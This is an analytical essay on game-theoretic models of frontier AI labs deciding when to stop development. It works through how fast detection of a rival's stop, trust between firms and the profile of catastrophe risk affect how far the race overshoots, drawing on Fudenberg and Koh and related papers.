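No fixed waiting time is stable in such a contest. If every animal waited for the same time, one that waited slightly longer would always win. If they all waited so long that each lost more than half the prize's value, an animal would do better by giving up immediately. Maynard Smith found that the stable pattern is random, with waiting times that follow an exponential distribution. At each moment, the chance that the opponent gives up, multiplied by the value of the prize, equals the loss from continuing to wait. On average, the two animals together lose as much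 by waiting as the prize is worth.

Maynard Smith also considered whether a contestant should reveal how long it intends to continue. If animals could announce any length of time without penalty, and the one that announced the shorter time had to retreat, the only rational announcement would be that it would go on forever. An AI company that says it will never slow down unless its rivals do has a similar motive, so its statement is weak evidence of what it would do.

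Maynard Smith observed that rational players would agree to toss a coin and have the loser retreat at once. Animals can settle a contest just as quickly by using any difference that both recognise, such as which of them arrived first, even if it doesn't affect who would win a longer contest. AI firms have a better option, since both do best by stopping on the same day. In the example, each then gets 10, which is more than either the first or the second to stop gets when news of the first stop is delayed. An agreed date could end the race if each firm were sure that the other would keep to it. But neither could check this until the news arrived, and a firm that doubted its rival might prefer to wait for confirmation.

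*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) applies the same kind of game to two firms in a shrinking market, each of which knows its own costs but not its rival's. The longer the rival stays, the more likely its costs are low, because a high-cost firm would probably have left. Classic wars of attrition have several equilibria, but this game has only one, because each firm may have costs so low that staying forever is its best choice whatever the other does. Unlike a firm that leaves a market, an AI developer that stops advancing keeps selling what it has built. This makes stopping less costly, but the developer remains exposed to whatever its rival does next.

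When both players know each other's payoffs, a war of attrition typically has efficient equilibria, in which neither player wastes time, as well as wasteful ones. *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information* considers equilibria in which players respond only to current conditions. It finds that none of these involve random waiting if payoffs fluctuate unpredictably and the two players would get different payoffs from quitting. AI companies differ from one another, which gives some hope that one would quit quickly. But they don't know each other's payoffs, and they may not see each other stop.

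In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the value lost by waiting also limits how long firms hold out. When both are developing, each loses value at an initial rate of (λ − α + β)/r, or 7.5 a year in the example, compared with the 10 it would get if both stopped at once. Detection doesn't affect this rate, but it does affect how much a firm gains by outlasting its rival. With an average detection lag of one month, a firm loses as much as that gain in about 26 days of joint racing, and with a lag of one week, in about 7 days. Faster detection therefore gives a firm less reason to wait for the other to stop first, and in equilibrium firms stop at a rate roughly proportional to the detection rate ω.

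## How tightly does fast detection cap the overshoot?

If firms stop at a rate roughly proportional to the detection rate, the race should pass the frozen-rival ceiling by a time roughly proportional to the average lag. Fudenberg and Koh prove a version of this that holds in every equilibrium. It is Proposition 9 in the August version of *Racing to Ruin* and Proposition 8 in the July version, where the proof is fuller.

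### The guarantee

Two numbers describe the race after the ceiling. The first, k, is the lowest erosion rate that two level firms face there. The second, Λ, is the highest sum of the hazard and erosion rates there, including the erosion a stopped firm suffers as its rival pulls ahead. (This Λ is a single number, unlike the accumulated hazard Λ(s) in the payoff formula.) The theorem requires k to be above zero and Λ to be finite. Not every plausible race meets this tail condition.

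With r as the discount rate and e as the constant 2.718, the critical detection rate is

ωcap = eΛ(r + Λ) / k

If ω is above ωcap, then in every equilibrium

expected overshoot past τR ≤ 1/ω + eΛ / (k(ω − ωcap))

The overshoot is the time from the ceiling to the date when the later firm plans to stop, whether or not a disaster comes first. It is zero if both firms stop by the ceiling. The expected overshoot is the average over the random detection lags and any random choices the firms make.

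The first term, 1/ω, is the average time the second firm takes to hear that the first has stopped. The second term limits how long the two firms can hold out before either stops. It becomes very large as ω falls towards ωcap, and below ωcap the theorem gives no bound.

### Why neither firm can hold out for long

The proof compares what a firm loses by stopping first with what both lose by racing on. In the previous section's example, the discount rate is 0.1, the own-scaling gain is 0.5, erosion is 0.25 and the hazard rate is constant at 1, all per year. The ceiling is at date zero, k is 0.25 and Λ is 1.25. If news of a stop takes a week on average, ω is 52.

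**A firm loses little by stopping now.** The joint-stop value, which a firm would get if both stopped today, is 10 here. A firm that stops alone loses at most a share Λ of that value to erosion and the hazard for each year until its rival learns of the stop. That takes 1/ω years on average, so the firm loses at most a share Λ/ω, or 2.4%, of the joint-stop value.

**Racing on together costs something every day.** If both firms continue for a short time dt and then stop together, each loses a share

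(λ − α + β)·dt

of the joint-stop value, by the same sum that gave the best common stopping date. Past the ceiling the hazard is at least as large as the own-scaling gain, so the net cost of joint delay is never less than β, and β is never less than k.

Later losses count for less today because they are discounted and because the position has already lost value by then. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider only a block of length 1/(r + Λ), which is 0.74 years here. Within a block, this reduction never takes the loss below k/e a year, so each firm loses at least 9.2% a year from joint delay.

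**A long wait is therefore irrational.** A firm that keeps racing must expect to do at least as well as it would by stopping now. It can get at most the joint-stop value on the date when either firm first stops. If it stops first, its best case is that the rival stops at the same moment. If the rival stops first, its best reply is to stop at once. So its expected loss from waiting until that date cannot exceed the 2.4% it would lose by stopping now. Waiting loses 9.2% a year, so the average wait is at most eΛ/(kω), or 0.26 years, counting only time within the block.

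The rival may already have stopped without the firm knowing. If so, the firm should stop immediately, so this possibility only strengthens its reason to stop.

**The same argument applies to every later block.** An average wait of 0.26 years within a block of 0.74 years means that the chance of getting through the whole block without a stop is at most 0.26/0.74, or 35%. This ratio equals ωcap/ω, which is where the critical rate comes from. When ω is below ωcap, the ratio exceeds one, and the argument no longer rules anything out. When ω is above it, the chance of getting through two blocks is at most 12%, and through three at most 4%. Adding up the possible waits gives

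0.26 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + …) = 0.40 years

until the first stop.

The second firm takes an average of one week to hear the news, which adds 0.02 years and brings the total to 0.42 years.

These steps hold in any equilibrium, whether the firms stop together, take turns at being the more likely one to stop, or choose their stopping dates at random.

### The bound in years

In this example the critical rate is 18.3 a year, which means an average lag of about 20 days. Monthly detection is too slow, so Proposition 9 gives no bound for it. With weekly detection the bound is 0.42 years, or about five months. With daily detection it is 0.042 years, or about 15 days.

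The bound on overshoot shrinks faster than the detection lag. Moving from weekly to daily detection cuts the lag by a factor of seven but the bound by a factor of ten, because weekly detection is not far above the critical rate. As detection becomes very fast, the bound approaches 14.6 times the average lag.

These large multiples overstate the possible overshoot in this example. Taken literally, the formula implies that rivals might race for five more months even if inspections caught every stop within a week on average, and that monthly inspections could be worthless. But the previous section showed that endless racing ceases to be an equilibrium once the average lag falls below 15 years, so firms eventually stop even with monthly or yearly news. Proposition 9 gives no limit on when they stop at those lags because its proof uses loose bounds to cover every race that meets the tail condition.

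### How much of the bound is slack

Some of the slack is easy to remove, because the proof uses k only as a floor on the net loss from joint delay, λ − α + β. When the hazard is well above the own-scaling gain, the actual loss is much larger than k. In the example it is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 a year, three times k.

The proof still works with 0.75 in place of 0.25. The step about stopping alone does not involve k. The step about joint delay needs only a net cost that stays between its floor and Λ, and 0.75 is below 1.25. The later steps use nothing else about k. Fudenberg and Koh do not make this change, but it lowers ωcap from 18.3 to 6.1 a year, which extends the theorem to average lags of up to two months. The bound becomes 0.85 years with monthly detection and 0.12 years with weekly.

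With a constant hazard, the blocks and the factor e are unnecessary as well, because the relevant values have exact formulas. If the first stop is X years away, continuing is worth at most

V + (10 − V)·e^(−0.85X)

to a firm that now earns 1 a year, where V is the race value of 1.18 and 0.85 is the discount rate plus the net cost of delay. With weekly detection, stopping now is worth 9.77. A firm will continue only if the average of e^(−0.85X) is at least (9.77 − 1.18)/(10 − 1.18), or 0.973. This must hold at every date until one of them stops. Integrating the condition over all dates limits the average wait for the first stop to 0.032 years, or 12 days.

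For any constant hazard above the own-scaling gain, the same calculation gives

expected overshoot ≤ 1/ω + (λ + β) / ((λ − α + β)(ω − ω̄))

where ω̄ is the previous section's threshold for endless racing. This bound is not in the paper, but it has the same form as Proposition 9. It replaces the critical rate of 18.3 with the threshold of 1/15, so it applies at every detection rate that rules out endless racing. The table compares the three bounds.

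| Average lag | Proposition 9 | With the true net cost of delay | With exact values for a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | no bound | 311 days | 81 days |
| One week | 154 days | 43 days | 19 days |
| One day | 15 days | 5.6 days | 2.7 days |

For very fast detection, the last column approaches 2.7 average lags, compared with 14.6 for Proposition 9.

The exact bound is also much less sensitive to the erosion rate than Proposition 9's bound. If the rate were 0.125 instead of 0.25, Proposition 9's bound for weekly news would rise from 0.42 years to 1.13, while the exact bound would rise only from 19 days to 20. Proposition 9's bound grows so much because its proof relies only on k to make waiting harmful. In this example, the hazard makes waiting harmful even when erosion is weak.

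A higher hazard loosens the bound in Proposition 9, because it raises Λ, but tightens the exact version, because (λ + β)/(λ − α + β) falls towards 1 as λ rises. The exact version is consistent with the previous section's finding that danger makes stopping first more attractive.

The improvement depends on the hazard being well above the own-scaling gain. In a race that reaches its ceiling gradually, the hazard equals the own-scaling gain at the ceiling, so the net cost of delay is just the erosion rate and k may be no exaggeration. If the example's hazard were constant at barely more than 0.5 a year, the true net cost would be about 0.25. For weekly news, Proposition 9 would then give 73 days and the exact version would give 28. Knowing the net cost would not help, so the whole reduction would come from dropping the blocks and the factor e.

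### How far firms would actually go

A bound on every equilibrium limits how far rational firms could overshoot, but it does not forecast the actual overshoot. In the example, both firms stopping together at the ceiling is an equilibrium at any detection rate, and it gives zero overshoot.

The two firms could agree, or come to expect, that both will stop on the same day some time after the ceiling. Just before that day, a firm that stopped alone would lose 12.5 a year from the hazard and the erosion together, while a firm that kept racing alongside its rival would lose 7.5 a year, because its own progress would offset part of the loss. Each firm would therefore rather wait for that day. Neither would continue past it, because its rival would already have stopped and the danger exceeds the gain from further progress.

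If the agreed day were too far off, a firm would do better to stop early and let its rival find out. The latest date that both firms would wait for is just over one day past the ceiling with daily detection, about eight days with weekly detection, and about 33 days with monthly detection. These late joint stops are equilibria even though both firms would have preferred to stop at the ceiling.

They also limit how far a better proof could lower the bound. With weekly news, any correct bound that covers every equilibrium must be at least eight days, and the exact version of the bound is already 19 days. The worst expected overshoot in this example is between these two figures. It follows that the worst-case overshoot itself is proportional to the lag, and shrinks no faster than the lag does as detection speeds up.

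Firms might instead stop at random, as in a classic war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh describe a symmetric equilibrium of this kind and put the typical overshoot at roughly 1/ω, or one average lag. Solving for such an equilibrium in the example gives a somewhat smaller overshoot. When detection is fast, each firm starts by stopping at a rate of about three-quarters of ω. The rate then climbs because firms stop faster than the news arrives, so a firm that has heard nothing thinks it increasingly likely that its rival has already stopped. Both firms have stopped within about 0.8 of an average lag, and the frontier ends on average about 0.6 lags past the ceiling. If news takes a week on average to arrive, that overshoot is between four and five days.

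With weekly news, the same example gives an overshoot of zero if the firms stop together at the ceiling, four or five days if they stop at random, and eight days if they settle on the latest joint date they would keep to. Proposition 9 guarantees only that the average overshoot is at most 154 days. The guarantee is valuable because it holds whichever equilibrium the firms are playing, but its constants are a poor guide to what monitoring would achieve.

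### From extra time to extra risk

The overshoot matters because it adds danger. At a constant hazard of 1 a year, an overshoot of exactly 0.42 years brings a 34% chance of disaster.

Proposition 9 limits only the average overshoot, and the same average can carry less risk if the overshoot varies. Suppose firms stop at the ceiling nine times out of ten and otherwise race for another 4.2 years. The average is still 0.42 years, but the chance of disaster is just under 10%, because a disaster can happen only once and the later years of a long race add little to its probability. For a given average, risk is highest when the overshoot is always the same length, so 34% is the highest risk the bound allows.

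The same conversion for weekly news gives a chance of disaster of up to 11% under the bound with the true net cost of delay, and up to 5% under the exact bound. A joint stop eight days late would carry a risk of about 2%. With monthly news, Proposition 9 allows any level of risk, while the exact bound limits it to 20%.

The example's hazard of 1 a year is close to the average in a scenario that Gan (2026) studies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In that scenario, three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, or an average of 0.92 a year. But Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an illustrative input at the upper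 end of a range. The hazard is also far from constant. Gan assumes that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability scale, which labs cross in about the last three months, so it averages roughly 4 a year during those months.

If the constant hazard in the example were 4 a year, Proposition 9 would give no bound unless the average lag were below 1.8 days. The exact version would still cover weekly news and would limit the overshoot to 15 days, slightly less than the 19 days at the lower hazard. But the maximum chance of disaster during the overshoot would triple, from 5% to 15%. Converting a limit on the overshoot into a limit on risk therefore requires knowing the hazard during that time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) bounds the probability of disaster directly, though in a different game where firms can pause and resume.

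The calculation can also start with an acceptable risk and give the detection lag required. Under Proposition 9, guaranteeing that the overshoot adds no more than a 1% chance of disaster at a hazard of 1 a year would require an average lag of about six hours. The exact version would require about 33 hours, or about ten hours if the hazard were 4 a year.

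## What must hold for profits and disaster risk?

Fast detection caps the overshoot only if profits and disaster risk change in certain ways as the technology advances. Fudenberg and Koh call their basic assumptions "fairly mild", and several are, but others could easily fail in a real AI race. The theorem on fast monitoring also doesn't apply to the growing hazard that they use to illustrate the cap.

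### When the ceiling is not final

The frozen-rival ceiling ends the race only because Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never falls as the frontier advances and that it crosses the own-scaling gain only once.

Suppose the hazard can fall over time. A firm's rival has stopped, and the firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year. The hazard is 1 a year for the next six months of development, drops to 0.1 for a year once safety methods catch up, and then becomes prohibitive. Under the usual rule, the firm should stop, because the initial hazard is twice the rate of profit growth. But if the firm earns 1 a year at the start and discounts at 10%, stopping immediately is worth 10 and continuing for eighteen months is worth 11.3, despite a 45% chance of disaster. The firm would therefore continue even if it saw its rival stop.

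The hazard that firms perceive can also fall just because nothing has gone wrong yet. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the hazard at every level of technology. Suppose instead that firms think a hazard of 1 a year and a hazard of 0.1 are equally likely. The average, 0.55, exceeds a gain of 0.5. After three months without a disaster, firms think the lower hazard is more likely, and the average drops below 0.5. To prevent this fall, both possible hazards would have to grow with the frontier by about 37% a year at first. People disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so such learning could be a serious problem for the assumption.

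A rise in the gain has the same effect as a fall in the hazard. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a lab with better internal models than its competitors makes faster progress on the next one. If this loop is strong, a firm's gain may grow as it pulls ahead of a stopped rival. The loop would also violate the assumption that all firms advance at the same fixed speed.

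A lopsided race can go further than a close one if a rival's progress lowers a firm's own-scaling gain, a case that Fudenberg and Koh rule out. In the earlier worked example, the ceiling was 2.29 years. Suppose the own-scaling gain is instead 0.5 minus 0.1 for each year of technology the rival has. The ceiling for two level firms then falls to 1.44 years. But if one firm never starts, the other continues until 2.29 years, because it still has the full gain of 0.5. A rival's progress could lower the gain in this way if the firms were competing for the same limited set of customers, since a better product would bring in less new business when the rival's product was also good.

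### Does a rival's progress keep hurting?

The cap on overshoot under delayed detection also needs the tail condition to hold. After the ceiling, the lowest erosion rate, k, must be above zero, and the highest sum of hazard and erosion, Λ, must be finite. Only two of Fudenberg and Koh's four example profit functions keep erosion above zero.

Erosion is constant by construction with exponential profits, and it is also constant between level firms in the contest for a shared prize. If a one-year lead in that contest is worth 73% of the prize, erosion is 0.5 a year while the firms are level and rises towards 1 for a firm that falls far behind.

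In the log-separable example, both firms' progress has diminishing returns. Each further year of a rival's development takes a smaller share of a firm's profit, and the erosion rate falls towards zero. The same happens in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Progress lowers production costs, and once a rival can produce for almost nothing, further progress barely changes how much it sells. In both cases k is zero, so the critical detection rate is infinite and the theorem gives no bound, however fast detection is.

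The result holds in both examples if we use the previous section's refinement, which replaces k with the lowest net cost of joint delay, λ − α + β. Diminishing returns shrink both the own-scaling gain and the erosion, but not the hazard, so in these two examples the net cost rises after the ceiling. The table uses a 10% discount rate and a constant hazard of 0.5 a year in the Cournot market and 1 a year in the others.

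| Profits | Erosion between level firms, long after the ceiling | Lowest net cost of joint delay | Bound for weekly news, as stated | Bound using the net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.25 | 0.75 | 154 days | 43 days |
| Shared prize | 0.5 | 0.7 | 143 days | 86 days |
| Log-separable | falls to 0 | 0.32 | none | 122 days |
| Cournot | falls to 0 | 0.25 | none | 73 days |

The fix fails if profit erosion fades while the hazard stays close to the gain. The firms would then lose almost nothing by continuing to race, and the proof could not rule out a long race. Everyone else would face the full hazard while the race lasted.

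### A hazard that grows without limit

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the ceiling mostly with a hazard that grows exponentially, as in the worked example with a ceiling of 2.29 years. Such a hazard has no upper limit, so Λ is infinite and the theorem again gives no bound.

Assuming that the hazard eventually levels off makes the theorem apply, but the result may be of little use. If the hazard in the worked example levels off at 1 a year, the theorem covers average detection lags of up to 20 days. If it levels off at 10 a year, the longest average lag covered is less than eight hours, because the theorem allows for the hazard at late dates that firms would hardly ever reach.

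The proof's first steps still give useful bounds when the hazard keeps growing. With weekly news, a firm that stops first at the ceiling loses at most 1.5% of what it would get if both stopped. If both keep racing during the following year, each loses at least 25% of that value per year. By the same comparison as before, the average wait for the first stop is at most 21 days, counting only that first year, and the chance that both firms are still racing at the end of the year is at most 6%. Later, a firm loses more by stopping first because the hazard is higher, but the loss from joint delay grows by a larger proportion. The unlimited hazard therefore seems to be a gap in the proof rather than a reason to expect a long overshoot.

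### How much danger will a firm accept?

A race can meet every assumption and still have a ceiling at a very dangerous level of technology. Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's profit by a fraction x, with its rival's technology unchanged. If p is the chance of disaster during that year, the firm breaks even when

(1 + x)(1 − p) = 1, which gives p = x/(1 + x)

Applied to a whole year, the rule that the hazard must reach the own-scaling gain means that a firm expecting 10% higher profits stops when the annual chance of disaster reaches 9%. A firm expecting 50% higher profits stops at 33%, and one expecting its profits to double stops at 50%.

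Few published estimates of the danger are that high. The 1% a year that Jones used as an illustration would stop only a firm with almost nothing left to gain. The scenario Gan studied has a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, or about 60% a year. Even that would not stop a firm whose own progress would raise its profit by more than about 150% in the year.

Revenue growth is a poor measure of the own-scaling gain, so a doubling of revenue in a year doesn't show that a lab would accept a 50% risk. The measure is off for two reasons that work in opposite directions. Some of the growth would have come anyway, as more customers adopted the existing models. But rivals' advances held the lab's revenue down, so its own progress was worth more than the growth shows.

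Suppose revenue doubles in a year, a continuous growth rate of 0.69, and half of that rate comes from wider adoption of existing models. If profit grows at the same rate as revenue, the other half, 0.35, is α − β, the gain when both firms advance together. With an erosion rate β of 0.25, the own-scaling gain α is 0.60. The firms would do best to stop together when the annual chance of disaster reaches 29%, but each deciding on its own would continue until it reached 45%.

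Development costs, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out, bring the ceiling forward. If a firm spends c times its current profit on development, stopping saves that money, and the rule becomes

λ = α − rc

If the gain is 0.5, the discount rate is 10% and development spending is twice the profit from existing products, the firm stops at a hazard of 0.3 instead of 0.5, which lowers the annual risk it accepts from 39% to 26%. The firm's patience now also matters, because a more patient firm gives less weight to this year's spending.

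### When stopping does not end the danger

The rule also changes if the danger comes from having the technology. An earlier section allowed for some leftover danger after both firms stop. Proposition 12, in Fudenberg and Koh's online appendix, treats the extreme case, where the hazard stays forever at the level the frontier has reached. With perfect monitoring, the frontier then never passes the first date at which

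α ≤ λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is the rate at which progress raises the hazard. A firm that stops at hazard λ has a position worth π/(r + λ), and the right-hand side is the proportional rate at which further progress shrinks that value by adding danger.

The level of the hazard no longer gives any firm a reason to stop. If the hazard is high but flat, λ′ is zero, and any firm with something to gain will continue, since stopping would not make it any safer. The 2.29-year ceiling in the worked example disappears because the hazard there grows at a rate of 0.4 a year, so the right-hand side can never exceed 0.4, which is less than the gain of 0.5.

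A high hazard can even encourage a firm to continue. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and rises by 0.1 with each year of development, and the firm's gain is 0.4. At a 10% discount rate, the right-hand side starts at 0.5 and drops below 0.4 after six months. The firm loses a little by advancing during those six months but gains from then on, so it never stops. Fudenberg and Koh exclude such cases with another single-crossing assumption.

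News that a rival has stopped is of little use in a race like this, because a firm that hears it still wants to continue, however dangerous the technology has become. The firm would want to stop only if stopping reduced the danger, for example because the firms also withdrew the riskiest systems from use.

### Separate dangers and more than two firms

In the main model, the danger depends only on the frontier. This assumption is less plausible if each lab might lose control of its own systems, because two labs would then create more danger than one.

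Proposition 11 covers this case, again assuming perfect monitoring. The ceiling is now the date when the own-scaling gain falls to the hazard created by a single active firm. If the two firms in the worked example each contribute half of the hazard, the ceiling moves from 2.29 years to 4.02. This is because the last firm still developing faces only its own half of the hazard. The best common stopping date is still 0.56 years, so the gap doubles to almost three and a half years.

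If profits are exponential and the firms' dangers are fully separate, there is no coordination problem past the ceiling. A firm that stops there immediately removes its own share of the danger, which is at least as large as its gain from continuing, so it does better to stop even if its rival never finds out. A detection lag therefore causes no overshoot past the ceiling, and faster monitoring would not help. All the overshoot happens before the ceiling, because each firm ignores the danger and lost profit it imposes on the other. A real race probably has both shared and separate danger, which would make monitoring less important than it is in the main model.

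The results under perfect monitoring extend to any number of firms, but the ceiling may move. If five firms instead of two compete for the shared prize, each starts with a fifth of it and has more to win from the others. With the earlier numbers, the own-scaling gain rises from 0.8 to 1.1 and the ceiling rises from about 3.5 years to 4.3, while the best common date doesn't change.

The cap on overshoot under delayed detection applies only to two firms. With five, the first firm to stop remains in danger until the other four stop. If each of them hears of the first stop independently, after an average of one week, the last hears after about two weeks on average. A firm that hears of one stop may also wait until it knows what the other three are doing.

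### One prize instead of a stream of profits

Fudenberg and Koh's firms have something to lose, because they continue to earn profits after they stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race for a single prize and reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two rivals each decide when to deploy an advanced AI system worth V. Deploying it costs I. With probability p the system is safe, and the first to deploy gets a share 1 − S of its value, leaving S for the other. If the system is unsafe, both suffer a loss of D. The payoffs are

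first to deploy: p(1 − S)V − (1 − p)D − I

second: pSV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from ruin is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels out of the comparison, and going first is better whenever the prize V exceeds I/(p(1 − 2S)). If the winner takes everything, deployment costs 10 and the system is 80% likely to be safe, the threshold is 12.5, whether the loss from ruin is 100 or 1,000. A player who counted that loss would need a prize of 37.5 in the first case and 262.5 in the second to break even. Between the two thresholds, rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the loss from ruin grows.

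The cancellation depends on comparing only two outcomes, and somebody deploys in both. Suppose the prize is 30 and the loss from ruin is 100. The player who deploys first gets −6 and the other gets −20, but if neither deploys, both get 0. A player who expects its rival to hold back will therefore hold back too. This is a coordination problem much like the one after the ceiling in the stopping game, and racing is only one of its possible outcomes. Tan rules out mutual restraint by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. That may describe how governments and labs see each other, but it is an assumption about beliefs and does not follow from the payoffs.

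In this game, news that a rival has deployed comes too late to prevent anything, whereas a firm in the stopping game can still respond by stopping when it learns that its rival has stopped. Useful monitoring here would therefore have to show that the rival is not about to deploy. Tan expects such evidence to calm the race while rivals are far from the goal, but warns that it could set off a final sprint when one of them gets close.

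Tan's main remedies change the payoffs instead, for example by sharing the prize. In the example with a loss of 100, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the level that a planner counting both players' losses would choose.

### Races to release

In other recent models, firms choose when to release a finished product, and waiting makes it safer. Firms in those models release too early, whereas firms in the stopping game continue developing for too long.

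In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), longer development improves a model's quality and reduces the harm from releasing it. The first firm to release gets the larger share of the market, and firms don't pay for the harm they cause. With 70% of the market going to the first firm and a discount rate of 10%, rivals release at date 0.38. A single firm with no rival would wait until 2.40, close to the socially best date of 2.64, even though it also ignores the harm. Rivals therefore release too early mainly because they fear being second. Adding more firms makes release even earlier, since the followers must divide what is left and each firm has more reason to go first.

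Everyone can see a public release at once, so the detection lag in this race is already close to zero, yet firms still rush. Qi finds that voluntary commitments to wait can work if breaches are observable and punished, but that firms otherwise ignore them. The proof assumes that a firm cannot release early once it has made a credible commitment, so the result depends mostly on enforcement. Monitoring can support enforcement by catching a firm that is preparing to break its commitment, but breaches must also be punished.

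In Choi and colleagues' model, firms can withdraw an unsafe system after release. Two firms can each release now, or run limited trials first and decide later. Releasing first wins a larger market share, which can push both firms to release too early. But a release also shows whether the technology is safe, and if the two systems are similar, the other firm learns this without releasing its own. Each may therefore wait for its rival to go first. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little, relative to what would maximise their joint profit. At still higher risk, neither firm releases early, which also maximises their joint profit.

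Here it is useful to know how a rival's system has performed, rather than whether the rival has stopped. If firms learned this sooner and more reliably, they would have more reason to let a rival release first. That would discourage rushed releases, but it could also leave both firms waiting for a test that neither wants to run. Such waiting may be good when the possible harm to society is large. Choi and colleagues find that society does best in that case if neither firm releases early, unless later benefits count for much more than present ones.

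## When does more information make a race worse?

The cap on overshoot under fast detection assumes two firms, each certain that its rival would stop on hearing the news and unsure only how soon the news will arrive. Fudenberg and Koh drop this certainty in the last part of their paper and find that faster detection can then destroy an agreement to stop that would have survived with slower detection. Other researchers find a related problem in models where rivals learn how capable each other's projects are, because this knowledge can lead them to take more risks.

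### Doubt that a rival would ever stop

Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", though it may be rational. A developer would continue after its rival had stopped if it believed the hazard was below its own-scaling gain. So would a government that cared more about winning than about the profits in the model.

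Trust, in this model, is the chance that the rival would stop when stopping is worthwhile, divided by the chance that it would never stop. Trust is therefore expressed as odds, so 1 means an even chance that the rival would stop, and 0.09 means a chance of about 8%.

Fudenberg and Koh add this doubt to their constant-hazard example, in which a firm gets 10 if both firms stop at once, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops but its rival never does. A firm that stops alone therefore gets 0.44 less than if both race forever. How much it must trust its rival before risking that loss depends on how the firms try to stop.

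One firm can stop first and rely on the other to follow when the news arrives. With faster news, a willing rival follows sooner, so the first firm gains more by stopping. It will take the risk if the odds are at least

0.44 / (stop value − 1.18)

where the stop value is again the payoff from stopping first against a rival that stops on hearing the news.

Alternatively, both firms can agree to stop on the same date. Each is then tempted to let the date pass, keep developing, and stop only when it has proof that the other kept its word. If the rival did stop, the firm that waits runs the hazard for longer than it needs to. If the rival will never stop, waiting saves the firm 0.44. Faster news shortens the dangerous wait and so strengthens the temptation. A firm keeps to the agreed date if the odds are at least

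0.44 / (10 − value of waiting)

where the value of waiting is what the firm gets by racing beside a rival that has stopped, until the news arrives.

The next table gives a firm's expected payoff at odds of 0.09. The first two rows apply if the firms have agreed on a date and the last two if they have not.

| The firm's choice | Average lag of four years | One year | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
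| Stop on the agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Let the date pass and wait for proof | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| Stop first | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Race on | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

With a lag of four years, the firm does better keeping the agreement than waiting for proof, because proof takes so long to arrive. With a lag of one year, both firms would rather wait for proof, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worse than racing at that lag, so neither firm stops. With a lag of three months, stopping first is better than racing.

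The agreed stop fails once the detection rate passes 0.43 a year, which is an average detection lag of 2.3 years. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only when the rate passes 1.79 a year, a lag of just under seven months. Between those rates, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.

### Three zones of trust

Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 10 describes what can happen at every level of trust. The example below assumes an average lag of two years.

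- At low trust, when a firm gives its rival less than an 8.7% chance of being willing to stop, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- At medium trust, between 8.7% and 17.4%, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop together immediately and another in which nobody ever stops.
- At high trust, above 17.4%, endless racing by both firms is no longer a certainty in any equilibrium. If both are willing to stop, the chance that they nevertheless race forever is at most the square of a ratio: the odds needed for stopping first, divided by the actual odds.

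The limit is a square because both firms have to hold out. Suppose firm 1 is willing to follow but very unlikely ever to stop first. While firm 1 is still racing, firm 2 can infer that it may well be willing to follow, and if that is likely enough, firm 2 stops. Both firms can therefore hold out forever only if each is fairly likely to have stopped already. This limits each firm's chance of holding out forever to the ratio, and because the firms randomise independently, the chance that both do so is at most the ratio squared. If each firm gives the other an even chance of being willing to follow, the limit is 4.4% with a two-year lag and 0.3% with a one-month lag.

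These zones assume that an agreed stop needs less trust than stopping first. In the example, the two requirements are equal at a lag of about 13 months and odds of 0.132, or a chance of about 12%. With faster detection, stopping first needs less trust than keeping to an agreed date, and the medium zone disappears. Firms with more trust than this may still abandon an agreed date as detection speeds up, but by then one of them is willing to stop first. At even odds, for example, monthly news is fast enough that each firm waits for proof instead of keeping the date. The result is a war of attrition, which is wasteful but very unlikely to last forever.

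Faster detection therefore turns a race that could have ended into an endless one only within a narrow range of trust levels. In the example, that range is odds of 0.074 to 0.132, or probabilities of about 7% to 12%. The average detection lag must also be between about four months and four years. A monitoring system that went straight from no information to monthly reports would skip the harmful range of lags.

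Below the band, an agreed stop never works, however slow detection is, so faster detection cannot undermine one. Faster detection may still help by making it worthwhile for a firm to stop first, but only if the odds are above 0.049, a probability of about 5%. At lower odds, even perfect monitoring fails because the other firm is too unlikely to follow the first in stopping.

The harmful band falls sharply as the hazard rises. With a hazard of 0.6 a year instead of 1, the same formulas put the band between 34% and 42%. With a hazard of 2, they put it between 1.4% and 2.6%. A firm needs more trust when the hazard is lower because it loses less by continuing to race after its rival has stopped. If the hazard equalled the own-scaling gain of 0.5, the firm would lose nothing by waiting for proof, so any doubt would break an agreement to stop. The example compares races with different constant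 hazards, not one race growing more dangerous, but it suggests that doubt does most damage to agreements close to the ceiling, and that firms that distrust each other may be unable to agree until the hazard has grown.

How much is lost also depends on whether the doubts are justified. Suppose the odds are 0.09 and each firm really does have only an 8% chance of being willing to stop. Both are willing less than 1% of the time, and otherwise at least one firm would have kept racing anyway, so faster detection destroys an agreement that would hardly ever have worked. But if both firms are willing to stop and merely distrust each other, they lose the agreement's entire benefit, because they would have stopped together and now race until disaster.

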